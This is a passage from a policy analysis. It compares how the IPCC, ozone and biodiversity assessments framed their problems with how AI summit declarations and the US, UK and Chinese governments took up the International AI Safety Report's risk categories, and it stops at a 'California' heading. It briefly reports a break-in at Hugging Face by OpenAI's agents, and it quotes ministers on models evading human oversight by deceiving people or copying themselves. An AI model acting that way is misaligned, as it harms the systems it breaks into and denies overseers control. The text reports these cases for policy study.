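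According to Hughes, the US Environmental Protection Agency and State Department supported a treaty, but the Department of Energy opposed action and criticised the Villach conclusions because officials had not taken part in reaching them. As a compromise, the United States proposed an assessment that governments would run themselves, which became the IPCC. Its mandate, which Bommasani quotes, included suggesting "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate".

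The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. The convention adopted the scientists' diagnosis that greenhouse gases from human activity were warming the planet, and made stabilising the concentration of those gases its goal. Governments were much less willing to commit to the cuts this required. IPCC scientists had calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60% to stabilise the climate. The convention contained no binding cuts, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrialised countries a target of cutting emissions by about 5%.

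Clark Miller, whose work Hughes also discusses, found an earlier and less obvious change in what scientists meant by "climate". In the early 1960s they used the word mainly for long-term weather patterns in a particular place or region, but by the late 1980s they were describing one global system. Governments had little reason to negotiate a world treaty while scientists treated climate as regional, because a drought was then a matter for the region where it happened.

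### One term, two definitions

The convention restricts "climate change" to the effects of "human activity that alters the composition of the global atmosphere", while the IPCC uses the term for any change in the climate over time, including natural change. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, cites a warning from John Zillman, a meteorologist who took part in the IPCC's work, that readers used to the convention's language would misunderstand IPCC scientists. When the scientists said the climate had changed over the past century, they meant only that it was different from before, but these readers would think they had blamed humans for it.

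Pielke, who taught environmental policy at the University of Colorado, asked his students to imagine two worlds. In one, fossil fuels warm the climate. In the other, a slightly brighter sun produces the same warming, with the same effects on people. Someone in every class would say that the second world needed no policy because the cause was natural, and another student would answer that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and insurance. The convention's definition of climate change excludes the warming in the second world because humans didn't cause it.

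The definition made it harder for poor countries to get money for measures such as flood prevention. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that finances projects under the convention, could pay only for the additional harm that human-caused climate change had done or would do. A country had to calculate that share and find somebody else to pay the rest. A flood barrier that stops only the additional water is useless, and the costs of the calculation made the money almost impossible to get. Pielke's earlier essay *What Is Climate Change?* (2004) adds that the convention's logic counts a flood barrier as a cost of climate change and ignores its benefits in floods that would have happened anyway.

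Pielke also blames the definition for politicising climate science and for much of the deadlock in the negotiations. If only human-caused change calls for a response, people who dislike the response have a reason to attack the evidence of human causes. That seems right, but a broader definition wouldn't have made fossil fuels any cheaper to give up, and the US Senate opposed binding cuts because of their cost. His thought experiment also leaves out that the narrow definition helps poor countries argue that rich ones should pay, because it connects the damage to the countries that caused the emissions.

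Adaptation has become more prominent since then without a new definition. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a global goal for it, yet Pielke (2025), in *The Bad Science and Bad Policy at the Heart of the Climate*, still objected that the two definitions differed. The flood barrier is his best evidence, because in that case the definition determined who got money. "Systemic risk" has a similar double meaning in AI policy, which can do much more harm when a legal duty or a budget depends on the term than when it is used in a speech.

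### Noting and welcoming

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. It appeared in October 2018, after governments had approved its summary. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference decides by consensus, so in the end it welcomed the report's "timely completion". Hughes opens her book about the IPCC with this dispute.

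Noting a document records that it exists, whereas welcoming it suggests that its contents should guide what happens next. The four states could therefore refuse to endorse the findings without disputing them. Their victory was mostly symbolic. The 2018 report had found that holding warming to about 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by around 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. In 2021 the climate conference in Glasgow adopted a text containing the same 45% cut and the goal of net zero around mid-century. Whether governments welcome an assessment does not determine how much of it they later use.

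### Why the IPCC didn't repeat Montreal

Haas doubts that his own theory fits the IPCC. In *When does power listen to truth?*, Haas (2004) argues that experts can produce "usable knowledge", which is accurate and which politicians can act on, only if their institutions protect them from political interference. According to Hughes, Haas regards the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control after scientists had pushed climate change up the agenda too quickly. Member governments elect the chair, for example, so they can keep out an effective member of the epistemic community. In 2002 they replaced Robert Watson, the organiser of the ozone assessments, as chair after the Bush administration declined to support him for a second term.

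The government control that Haas dislikes may also be a source of influence. Buck and colleagues also note that negotiators in the UN climate talks rarely reopen what governments have approved, and they might well be more willing to question a text that scientists had written alone. Haas later seems to accept part of this point. *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (Haas 2018) argues that science has influence to the extent that the relevant audiences consider its institutions legitimate. For the IPCC, those audiences include the governments that want a say in the text.

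Grundmann, unlike Haas, complains that the IPCC's scientists were too united. He argues that scientists who might have campaigned as Rowland had stayed within the official consensus, leaving the American media to sceptics. In December 1999, after draft chapters had leaked, the heads of one IPCC working group told their authors to answer journalists with "no comment". Grundmann calls his lesson speculative, and it rests on comparing ozone depletion with climate change, which differ in many other ways, including that replacing a refrigerant is a smaller undertaking than replacing coal and oil.

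Hughes's other sources suggest that scientists never had a finished definition of the problem for politicians to distort. Steven Bernstein, a political scientist, found that governments accepted new environmental ideas once they fitted with economic growth and free markets. After its first report, the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change brought in more economists and concentrated more on cost-effective measures, mainly to make its work more relevant to governments. The Kyoto Protocol then let countries trade emission rights. Maarten Hajer found a similar preference for familiar approaches in his study of acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands. The idea that industry had to be redesigned prevailed in the debate, but officials mostly continued to treat pollution after it had been produced.

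Hughes's own account starts from who has "the power to define climate change for collective response". In *Situating the IPCC as a Practice of Writing*, Hughes (2024) treats climate politics as a struggle to name the problem. She sees a struggle over how the world distributes economic, social and political resources behind the arguments over whether warming is real and who is responsible. In *Writing the meaning of climate change together and alone*, she adds that how the IPCC writes about climate change reflects this distribution. For instance, a country with many climate scientists and a large delegation can propose more authors and argue over more sentences than a small island state.

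This theory is a more useful starting point for AI than the idea that governments restrain scientists, because the countries with most of the leading companies, computing power and researchers are likely to shape an assessment of AI even if no government approves its text. But the theory is hard to refute, since almost any assessment will reflect somebody's resources. A critic would need to show which sentences would have changed if those resources had been distributed differently.

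### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC, the climate convention and the main international assessment body for biodiversity. He did so even though the American government had proposed an intergovernmental climate panel so that officials would have a part in its conclusions, and American delegates had since helped approve the wording of six rounds of reports.

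The climate convention is harder to leave than the IPCC. A country must give written notice and wait a year before its withdrawal from the convention takes effect. The Senate approved the treaty in 1992, so American lawyers dispute whether a president can withdraw unilaterally. IPCC membership imposes no treaty obligations, so leaving it involves neither obstacle. The convention's definition of climate change still applies to its remaining members, and observer organisations can still nominate American scientists as IPCC authors. The definition therefore remains a basis for other countries' cooperation after the change of government in Washington, but it has lost most of its influence on the United States, the second-largest emitter.

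### Biodiversity: a definition reopened from inside

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, is roughly the IPCC's counterpart for nature. The "ecosystem services" in its name are the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water, timber and the pollination of crops. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study, popularized the term in 2005. In these terms, losing nature means losing something useful, which often has a price. If a forest prevents floods downstream, one obvious remedy is to pay its owner to keep it.

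Some IPBES experts thought this too narrow. People who regard a river as an ancestor don't think of it as a supplier of services, and a price wouldn't reflect what they stand to lose. In 2017 IPBES began using "nature's contributions to people" instead, and Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended the change in *Science* the following year. Their version includes harmful contributions, such as the spread of disease. It also treats culture as affecting how people see all of nature's contributions, whereas the older scheme had put cultural services in a separate category. Ecosystem services researchers replied that their field already covered most of this and that a second term would cause confusion.

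Neither side won outright. IPBES kept "ecosystem services" in its name, and the global biodiversity agreement of December 2022 refers to "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". A finance ministry can read that phrase as referring to assets, and an indigenous delegation can read it as recognizing other values. It is hard to find a target in the agreement that the old term would have changed. The best-known one, to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030, doesn't depend on either term.

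The IPBES case shows that experts can broaden a concept even after governments have put it in an organisation's name. IPBES's member governments had to approve its main texts, which may be why the new term appeared in an international agreement in less than six years. Bengio also changed the scope of his assessment in 2026, but he narrowed its list of risks and did so on his own authority.

### When a definition holds

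Three conditions help to explain why the ozone definition held better than the others. The table compares them with the situation in AI.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Biodiversity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, with DuPont in the lead | No, almost everyone emits | No, causes include farming, fishing and building | Yes for the most advanced models, no for their everyday use |
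| Available substitutes | Yes for most uses, many of them after regulation | Partly, and improving | Few, since nothing replaces an extinct species | Partly, in the form of safer models |
| Treaty that relies on expert assessment | Yes, with regular reviews | Yes, but with weaker duties | Partly | No treaty gives the Report this role |

Of the conditions in the CFC case, the small number of producers applies best to AI. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so persuading one or two of them could change the position of the rest, as persuading DuPont did. But DuPont could hope to sell the replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that holds back a powerful model may just lose customers to a competitor. The comparison also works only for risks that developers can control, such as help with biological weapons. Job losses look much more like the climate problem because they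 depend on the decisions of a great many employers.

The parallel between ozone and AI is weaker when it comes to substitutes. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a model that can't find flaws in software is less useful to the people who repair them. The ozone case gives a reason to distrust companies that say no alternative exists, since CFC producers said so for years. Substitutes can also bring their own problems. Bass Connections, a research programme at Duke University, traces how industry moved from CFCs to gases that did less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Even the ozone treaty came under strain where users thought they had no good substitute. E-International Relations reports that in 2003 the United States warned that its leadership role was at risk in a dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide that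 strawberry growers wanted to keep.

The Montreal Protocol helped governments deal with such surprises by requiring them to review its controls at least every four years, using panels of experts. Governments sped up the removal of one group of substitutes in 2007, and in 2016 they agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, this time because of global warming. The Report provides no comparable route from new findings about AI to binding rules. A treaty wouldn't be enough by itself, though, since the climate convention also relies on expert advice and has achieved much less.

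Three environmental cases, only one of them a clear success, are too few to show which of the conditions mattered most. Public alarm may have mattered as much as any of them, as Grundmann believes. Ozone and climate negotiators also had a quantity they could measure and agree to control, which their counterparts in biodiversity and AI lack. Governments can check whether the concentration of chlorine or carbon dioxide in the air is rising. No single number measures loss of control, manipulation and unemployment together, so a government that prefers a different definition of the AI problem can also choose a different measure of success.

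## What the summit declarations took from the Report

No treaty gives the International AI Safety Report a role in making rules. AI's closest equivalent to the UN climate conferences is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments have agreed at least one written declaration at each of the four summits so far. The Report appears only in the texts from the Seoul summit in May 2024. None of the texts from the four summits contains the terms "malicious use", "malfunction" or "systemic risk".

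The last column of the table rates each text on the four-step scale. A text reaches the first step by citing the Report and the second by using the Report's terms as the Report does.

| Text | Kind of AI | Risks named | Role of the Report | Which of the US, UK and China endorsed it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI in particular | Misuse and issues of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | None (the Report didn't exist yet) | All three | None |
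| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | AI in general, with a passage on frontier developers | A "broad range of risks", not listed | An assessment that can guide policy | US and UK | First |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Current and frontier AI | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Ministers noted the Interim Report and looked forward to the full one | US and UK | First |
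| Paris Statement, February 2025 | AI in general | Harm to information integrity; market concentration | None | China | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | AI in general | None | None | All three | None |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, comes close to a full definition of the problem. It describes the harm as serious or even catastrophic damage from the most capable models. This is partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes misuse and failures of control hard to predict. The declaration says developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and its remedies include testing, evaluation and openness about developers' plans.

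The Bletchley Declaration can't have taken anything from the Report, because Bengio's team hadn't started writing it. The delegates resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but the declaration doesn't mention a report. In its statement to Parliament, the British government listed Bengio's "State of the Science" report as a separate outcome of the summit. The declaration also covered slightly more than the Report later did, since its definition of "frontier AI" included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

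Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annex on safety science, both included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the annex, they said they intended to use assessments such as the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is the strongest commitment to the Report in any summit text, although "where appropriate" lets each government decide when it applies.

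Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement the next day. They were more cautious about the Report and only "noted" the publication of the interim edition, the same verb that four oil-producing states had insisted on for an IPCC report in 2018. The ministers did resolve to work together on future reports of this kind.

The ministers were much more specific about the risks. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Report has sections on both subjects. But the ministers' terms were "misuse" and "misalignment", and the Interim Report had come out only that month. The Bletchley text had already covered misuse and control in November. The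 overlap is therefore too weak to put the statement on the second step.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards. A threshold might be a model's ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through the main steps of making a pathogen. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the closest any summit came to giving governments a task based on a definition of AI risk.

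China endorsed neither Seoul text. It had supported commissioning the Report and nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, but it has never endorsed a summit declaration that mentions the Report.

The move away from safety had already begun in Seoul. The first meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but the second, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired, was called the "AI Seoul Summit". Leaders there described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own section in their statement. The safety section still came first and was the most detailed.

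### Paris: from safety to action

France called the third meeting the "AI Action Summit". The statement agreed there, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. It omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to the integrity of information. A short paragraph near the end credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with progress on safety and notes the voluntary commitments that began there.

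The statement covers much of what the 2025 Report, published twelve days before the summit, called systemic risks. It discusses jobs, market concentration, energy use, intellectual property and unequal access to AI, all of which the Report had covered. The signatories mostly turned these concerns into projects. For example, they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They left out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the Seoul ministers and the EU's Code of Practice treat as most serious.

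It is hard to credit the Report with this choice of subjects, since governments had worried about jobs and energy long before it existed. The signatories also didn't mention the Report, which had just come out. They instead reaffirmed their commitment to set up the UN's scientific panel on AI, which would not exist for another six months.

Fifty-eight countries, including China, endorsed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, ThePrint reported. Britain had commissioned the Report and paid for most of it, but its refusal isn't evidence of what it thought of the Report, because the statement didn't mention the Report.

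### New Delhi: seven pillars instead of risks

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, endorsed its declaration, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It has seven pillars, or "chakras", each of which includes something for countries to share. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest subject in the 2025 Report's list of risks.

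| Pillar | What countries would share | Nearest risk in the 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to AI | Global research divide |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses | None |
| Secure and trusted AI | A collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Reliability, loosely |
| Science | A network of research institutions | Global research divide |
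| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | None |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining and a workforce playbook | Labour market |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on efficient AI | Environment |

Carol Bacchi's method is to work back from a proposal to the problem it implies. By this method, nearly all the pillars imply that the problem is a shortage. Some countries lack computing power or research facilities, workers lack skills, and successful projects in one place remain unknown in another. The remedy is to share more. This account leaves out attacks that use AI and developers who release dangerous models, so it includes nobody who needs to be restrained, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

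The security pillar comes closest to the earlier declarations. At Bletchley, delegates called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks of frontier AI. In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They mentioned industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation as remedies.

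The new edition of the Report was less relevant to the summit's agenda than the 2025 edition. Bengio's team published it two weeks before the summit, without the earlier sections on the global research divide and the environment, both of which correspond to pillars in the declaration. It kept all four sections on malicious use, although none of them corresponds to a pillar. Of the two systemic risks it covered, only the labour market had a clear counterpart in New Delhi.

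The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The declarations suggest that most of this shift had already happened by the Paris summit. "Theoretical" also poorly describes the hazards governments stopped discussing, since criminals were already using AI for fraud and cyberattacks.

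### On the programme, but not in the text

Bengio's team timed every edition for a summit. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that India's summit would showcase it. A summit gives the Report an audience of ministers and journalists. But a presentation takes up only an hour of the programme, and delegates may have agreed on the declaration before they arrive.

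The 2025 Report had little time to influence the wording of the Paris summit statement. It came out on 29 January, and by 7 February EU delegations had a draft of the statement, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). That draft is nearly identical to the version that participants adopted a few days later. The main change was to a sentence in which participants claimed to have worked towards a map of AI governance. In the final version, they only took note of discussions in other forums.

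The same thing happened a year later. The 2026 Report came out on 3 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contains the seven pillars and almost every sentence of the final text. Neither draft mentions the Report.

The Report's lateness is only part of the explanation. France and India both had nominees on the panel that reviewed it before publication, so their governments had early access to its contents. Citing a report also takes only a sentence, and the Seoul ministers included one about an edition published that same month.

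The drafts can't show whether anyone proposed naming the Report earlier. If one government had proposed it and another had struck it out, that would be a sign of opposition, but it is just as possible that nobody thought of it.

### Two sets of forewords

Ministers from the host countries introduce each full edition, and they define the problem differently from the scientists who wrote the chapters. In their foreword to the 2025 Report, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain begin with the opportunities for growth, modern public services and better lives. They call the report "a global reference point" and say safety matters because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust.

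Narayan goes further in his 2026 foreword. He wants a shared understanding of what AI can do, and he wants that understanding to "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. The foreword doesn't contain the word "risk", although the Report is largely about risks.

Both forewords present slow adoption as the harm to avoid, a lack of trust as its cause, and better information as the main remedy. The chapters describe harm from attackers, system failures and the spread of AI through the economy. More trust wouldn't prevent any of these and could make some of them worse. For instance, the Report's section on autonomy describes people who fail to correct an AI system's mistakes because they overrate it.

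The foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw is titled "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", which would also suit the New Delhi Declaration. But he also recommends testing models, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and making safety commitments that take effect when a model crosses them. He calls the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature". His one-page foreword contains more about the risks of AI than the whole declaration from the summit his government hosted about two weeks later.

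Vaishnaw's foreword suggests that the hosts knew of the Report's concerns and left risk out for some other reason. Forewords are partly a courtesy, and a minister's staff may write one without reading 200 pages, but somebody in the Indian government knew the material well enough to summarise it.

### Why the declarations drifted

One explanation is that each host chooses an agenda that suits its national aims, whatever the scientists have found. The change of themes fits this well. Britain wanted to lead on frontier safety and India on access for developing countries, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* interprets the New Delhi meeting as India's attempt to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which helps explain why the Paris and New Delhi declarations have so much in common.

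However, hosts need other governments to sign, and the hosts' aims don't explain why countries that had asked for thresholds in Seoul accepted a text without them. The need to get ninety countries to agree may have encouraged vague language, but it can't be the whole reason. The United States and China had both accepted a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and the United States and Britain didn't sign the Paris Statement even though it said so little about risk.

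A second explanation, more flattering to the Report, is that once governments had a respected assessment of the risks, their leaders no longer needed to debate them and could spend the summits on jobs, energy and access. The Seoul ministers gave this explanation some support when they looked to future reports for a shared understanding of the risks. Chappaz and Kyle's phrase about a global reference point also fits it.

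Work on severe risks moved out of the summits, but mostly not to the Report. By 2026 much of the practical work had moved to the EU's rules, the government safety institutes and the companies, twelve of which published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Report couldn't have finished the summits' work on thresholds, because deciding how much risk is too much is a policy choice and the Report makes no recommendations. Only governments could have set the thresholds. The later declarations didn't hand the subject to the Report either. The Seoul texts had directed readers to it, but the Paris signatories named the UN panel instead, and the New Delhi signatories named no scientific assessment.

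Later events in France favour the first explanation. On 9 November 2026 President Macron, who had hosted the AI Action Summit, brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in person and online, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) lists the three priorities he announced: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose title includes "safety", the word France had left out of the summit's name.

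According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, and developers commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. This wording is closer to the Report's than that of any summit declaration. The same article notes that the French presidency's announcement had no timetable or penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

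Macron was president of France in both February 2025 and November 2026, and each time he had a recent edition of the Report to draw on. The main difference was what had happened in between, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Macron didn't name an incident in his post, but he wrote that the risks to collective security had already become evident. The Report had not kept severe risks on the agenda of his 2025 summit, and it didn't remove the need to discuss them again.

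Norway and Finland had also issued a call for control of frontier models. Its signatories include 32 states and the European Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, compared with 17 states for the Paris Call. Both groups are much smaller than the ninety countries in New Delhi, and both calls are separate from the regular series of summits.

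### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next regular summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss officials told ThePrint they chose its official name, "Geneva AI Summit", for inclusivity and neutrality. The name does not mention safety, action or impact. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to make its use trustworthy and safe. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme.

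Switzerland's plans for the 2027 Geneva summit also reflect its national interests. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that the minister Albert Rösti wants to present the country as a place for research and innovation, with minimal regulation, and that members of all six parliamentary groups have asked the government to be more ambitious and put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA* adds that they want extreme risks on the agenda and verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations.

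The government may now support the request. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* is a column in Inside IT by Gerhard Andrey, one of the members behind the request. He writes that ministers hesitated at first but now recommend that parliament accept it. He hopes Geneva can become a place where countries negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel is for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. However, Andrey has an interest in describing his own request as a success, and the government's published theme is still innovation and trust.

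Even if a Geneva text adopted the Report's definition in full, the definition would soon face the fourth step, which is to survive a change of host. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and will have its own reasons for choosing a theme.

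## What national governments took from the Report, and what can be credited to it

Governments that leave the International AI Safety Report out of their summit declarations might still use it at home, where a definition can determine what an agency investigates or what a company must do. Outside the EU, the clearest uses are in Australia and California. Britain funds most of the Report but relies mainly on terms it used before the Report existed.

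The table applies the four-step scale: a text cites the Report, uses its terms with the same meaning, attaches duties or money to them, and keeps them through a change of government.

| Government | Main texts | What they share with the Report | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Response on AI regulation (February 2024); renaming of the AI Safety Institute (February 2025) | Similar risks under older names; ministers praise the Report | First |
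| United States | Orders and agreements of 2025 and 2026 | Testing for severe risks, mostly without the word "safety" | First in 2024, as a signatory in Seoul; none since |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Several of the same risks, sorted differently | None |
| California | Expert report on frontier AI (June 2025); the law SB 53 (September 2025) | The expert report repeats the three categories; the law covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Second for the expert report; the law has duties but not the Report's terms |
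| Australia | Web page on the 2026 Report; plans for a safety institute | The page repeats the three categories | Second, but only in a summary |

### The United Kingdom

In February 2024, three months before the Interim Report came out, the British government's response to a consultation on AI regulation divided the risks of advanced AI into societal harms, misuse and "autonomy risks", which include people losing control of a system. These categories are close to the Report's systemic risks, malicious use and loss of control, but the scheme has no equivalent of the Report's broader heading of malfunctions. Officials had already used much the same division in their discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, so they didn't get it from the Report.

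The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, sixteen days after the 2025 Report was published. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, added that the institute's scientists would not be deciding what counted as bias. The 2025 Report covered all of these security risks, but it also had sections on bias, privacy and the environment, so ministers adopted at most part of its list of risks.

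A year later Bengio's team narrowed the Report in a similar way, dropping bias and keeping all four sections on malicious use. Because the British government had narrowed its focus first, it may have influenced the Report more than the reverse. Most of the Report's secretariat works at the institute, so ideas could easily have passed either way. Bengio gave other reasons for the change, and nothing public shows that officials asked for it.

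Britain, the Report's main sponsor, has also stayed out of several international texts on AI. It refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, and a spokesperson quoted in Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". In 2026, Britain was missing at first from the two international texts closest to the Report's concerns. It did not join the call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched in September. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, took part remotely in President Macron's November meeting on AI safety and, according to Libnanews, offered the institute's expertise, but Britain was not among the six countries that signed the resulting Paris Call at its launch.

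### The United States

The United States took part in the panel for the first two publications and commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to sign the final version. No government approves the Report's wording, so signing would only have listed the United States among its backers. The Department of Commerce did not explain the decision.

The administration may have disliked the Report's content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, as it was in climate policy. The general withdrawal probably explains a large part of the decision. But the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later that February, so it was still willing to support an international text on AI. That declaration does not mention risk, which suggests that the Report's subject was at least part of the reason.

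American officials had been dropping the word "safety" for a year. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes the steps. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later, the government's standards agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The American AI Safety Institute lost the word in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

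Much of the work continued under the new name. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks. The United States also stayed in the international network of safety institutes, which has itself dropped "safety" from its title. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the center agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for identifying the most capable models. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but the order rules out any compulsory licence.

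That month the administration also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. SecurityWeek reports that Macron criticised the directive but thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models. The United States had come to treat advanced AI as a security problem, much as the Report does in its chapters on weapons and cyberattacks, but it rejected the Report's vocabulary and international setting.

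The four-step scale does not fit this case well, because it assumes that a government adopts the terminology first and the duties later, while the American government dropped the terminology and kept some of the practice. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to propose cooperation on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety without using the label "AI safety". It also suggests that such contacts could continue through the Report's writing group.

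In public, American officials offered a rival definition. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, they launched a declaration on "AI opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In this account, the harm is lost growth caused by regulation. According to Tanner and colleagues, 34 other countries signed the accompanying statement.

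### An accord and a dialogue

By late September the American position looked isolated. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. In the same week, though, the administration made two agreements about the dangers of AI.

The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange on AI. Axios uses the American name for the exchange in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments can talk without sharing a definition of the risk or even a name for the talks. Their most concrete agreement concerns incidents, which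 they can report to each other without first agreeing on what kind of risk an incident represents.

Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. By Bacchi's method, these remedies imply that the problem is weak management inside a few firms. That overlaps with the Report's chapter on risk management, which discusses company practices at length. But auditors and board committees are standard remedies in corporate law, so the signatories could have proposed them without reading about AI.

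### China

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, four months after the Interim Report, and revised it a year later. The Framework does not cite the Report, although China has a nominee on the Report's panel.

The Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed models or poor data, and those that arise when people apply it. The revised version adds a third group for wider effects on society and the environment, which resembles the Report's systemic risks. But the first two groups cut across the Report's categories of malicious use and malfunctions. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data and an engineer who trains it on bad data by mistake both create inherent risks in the Chinese scheme, whereas the Report would put the attacker under malicious use. The 2024 version also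 places loss of control among ethical risks, alongside discrimination, while the Report treats it as an extreme kind of malfunction.

This division suits a committee that writes technical standards, because it separates what a developer should fix in the product from what a user should do with it. Intent matters less to such a committee than to a police force. The risks themselves overlap considerably, since both documents cover weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control. But China had already accepted a warning at Bletchley about misuse and control, so the overlap is poor evidence that it borrowed from the Report.

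China puts more weight on access. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. At the Shanghai conference, Chinese officials released a collection of successful uses of AI and a cooperation plan that includes security governance as one of eight areas.

### California

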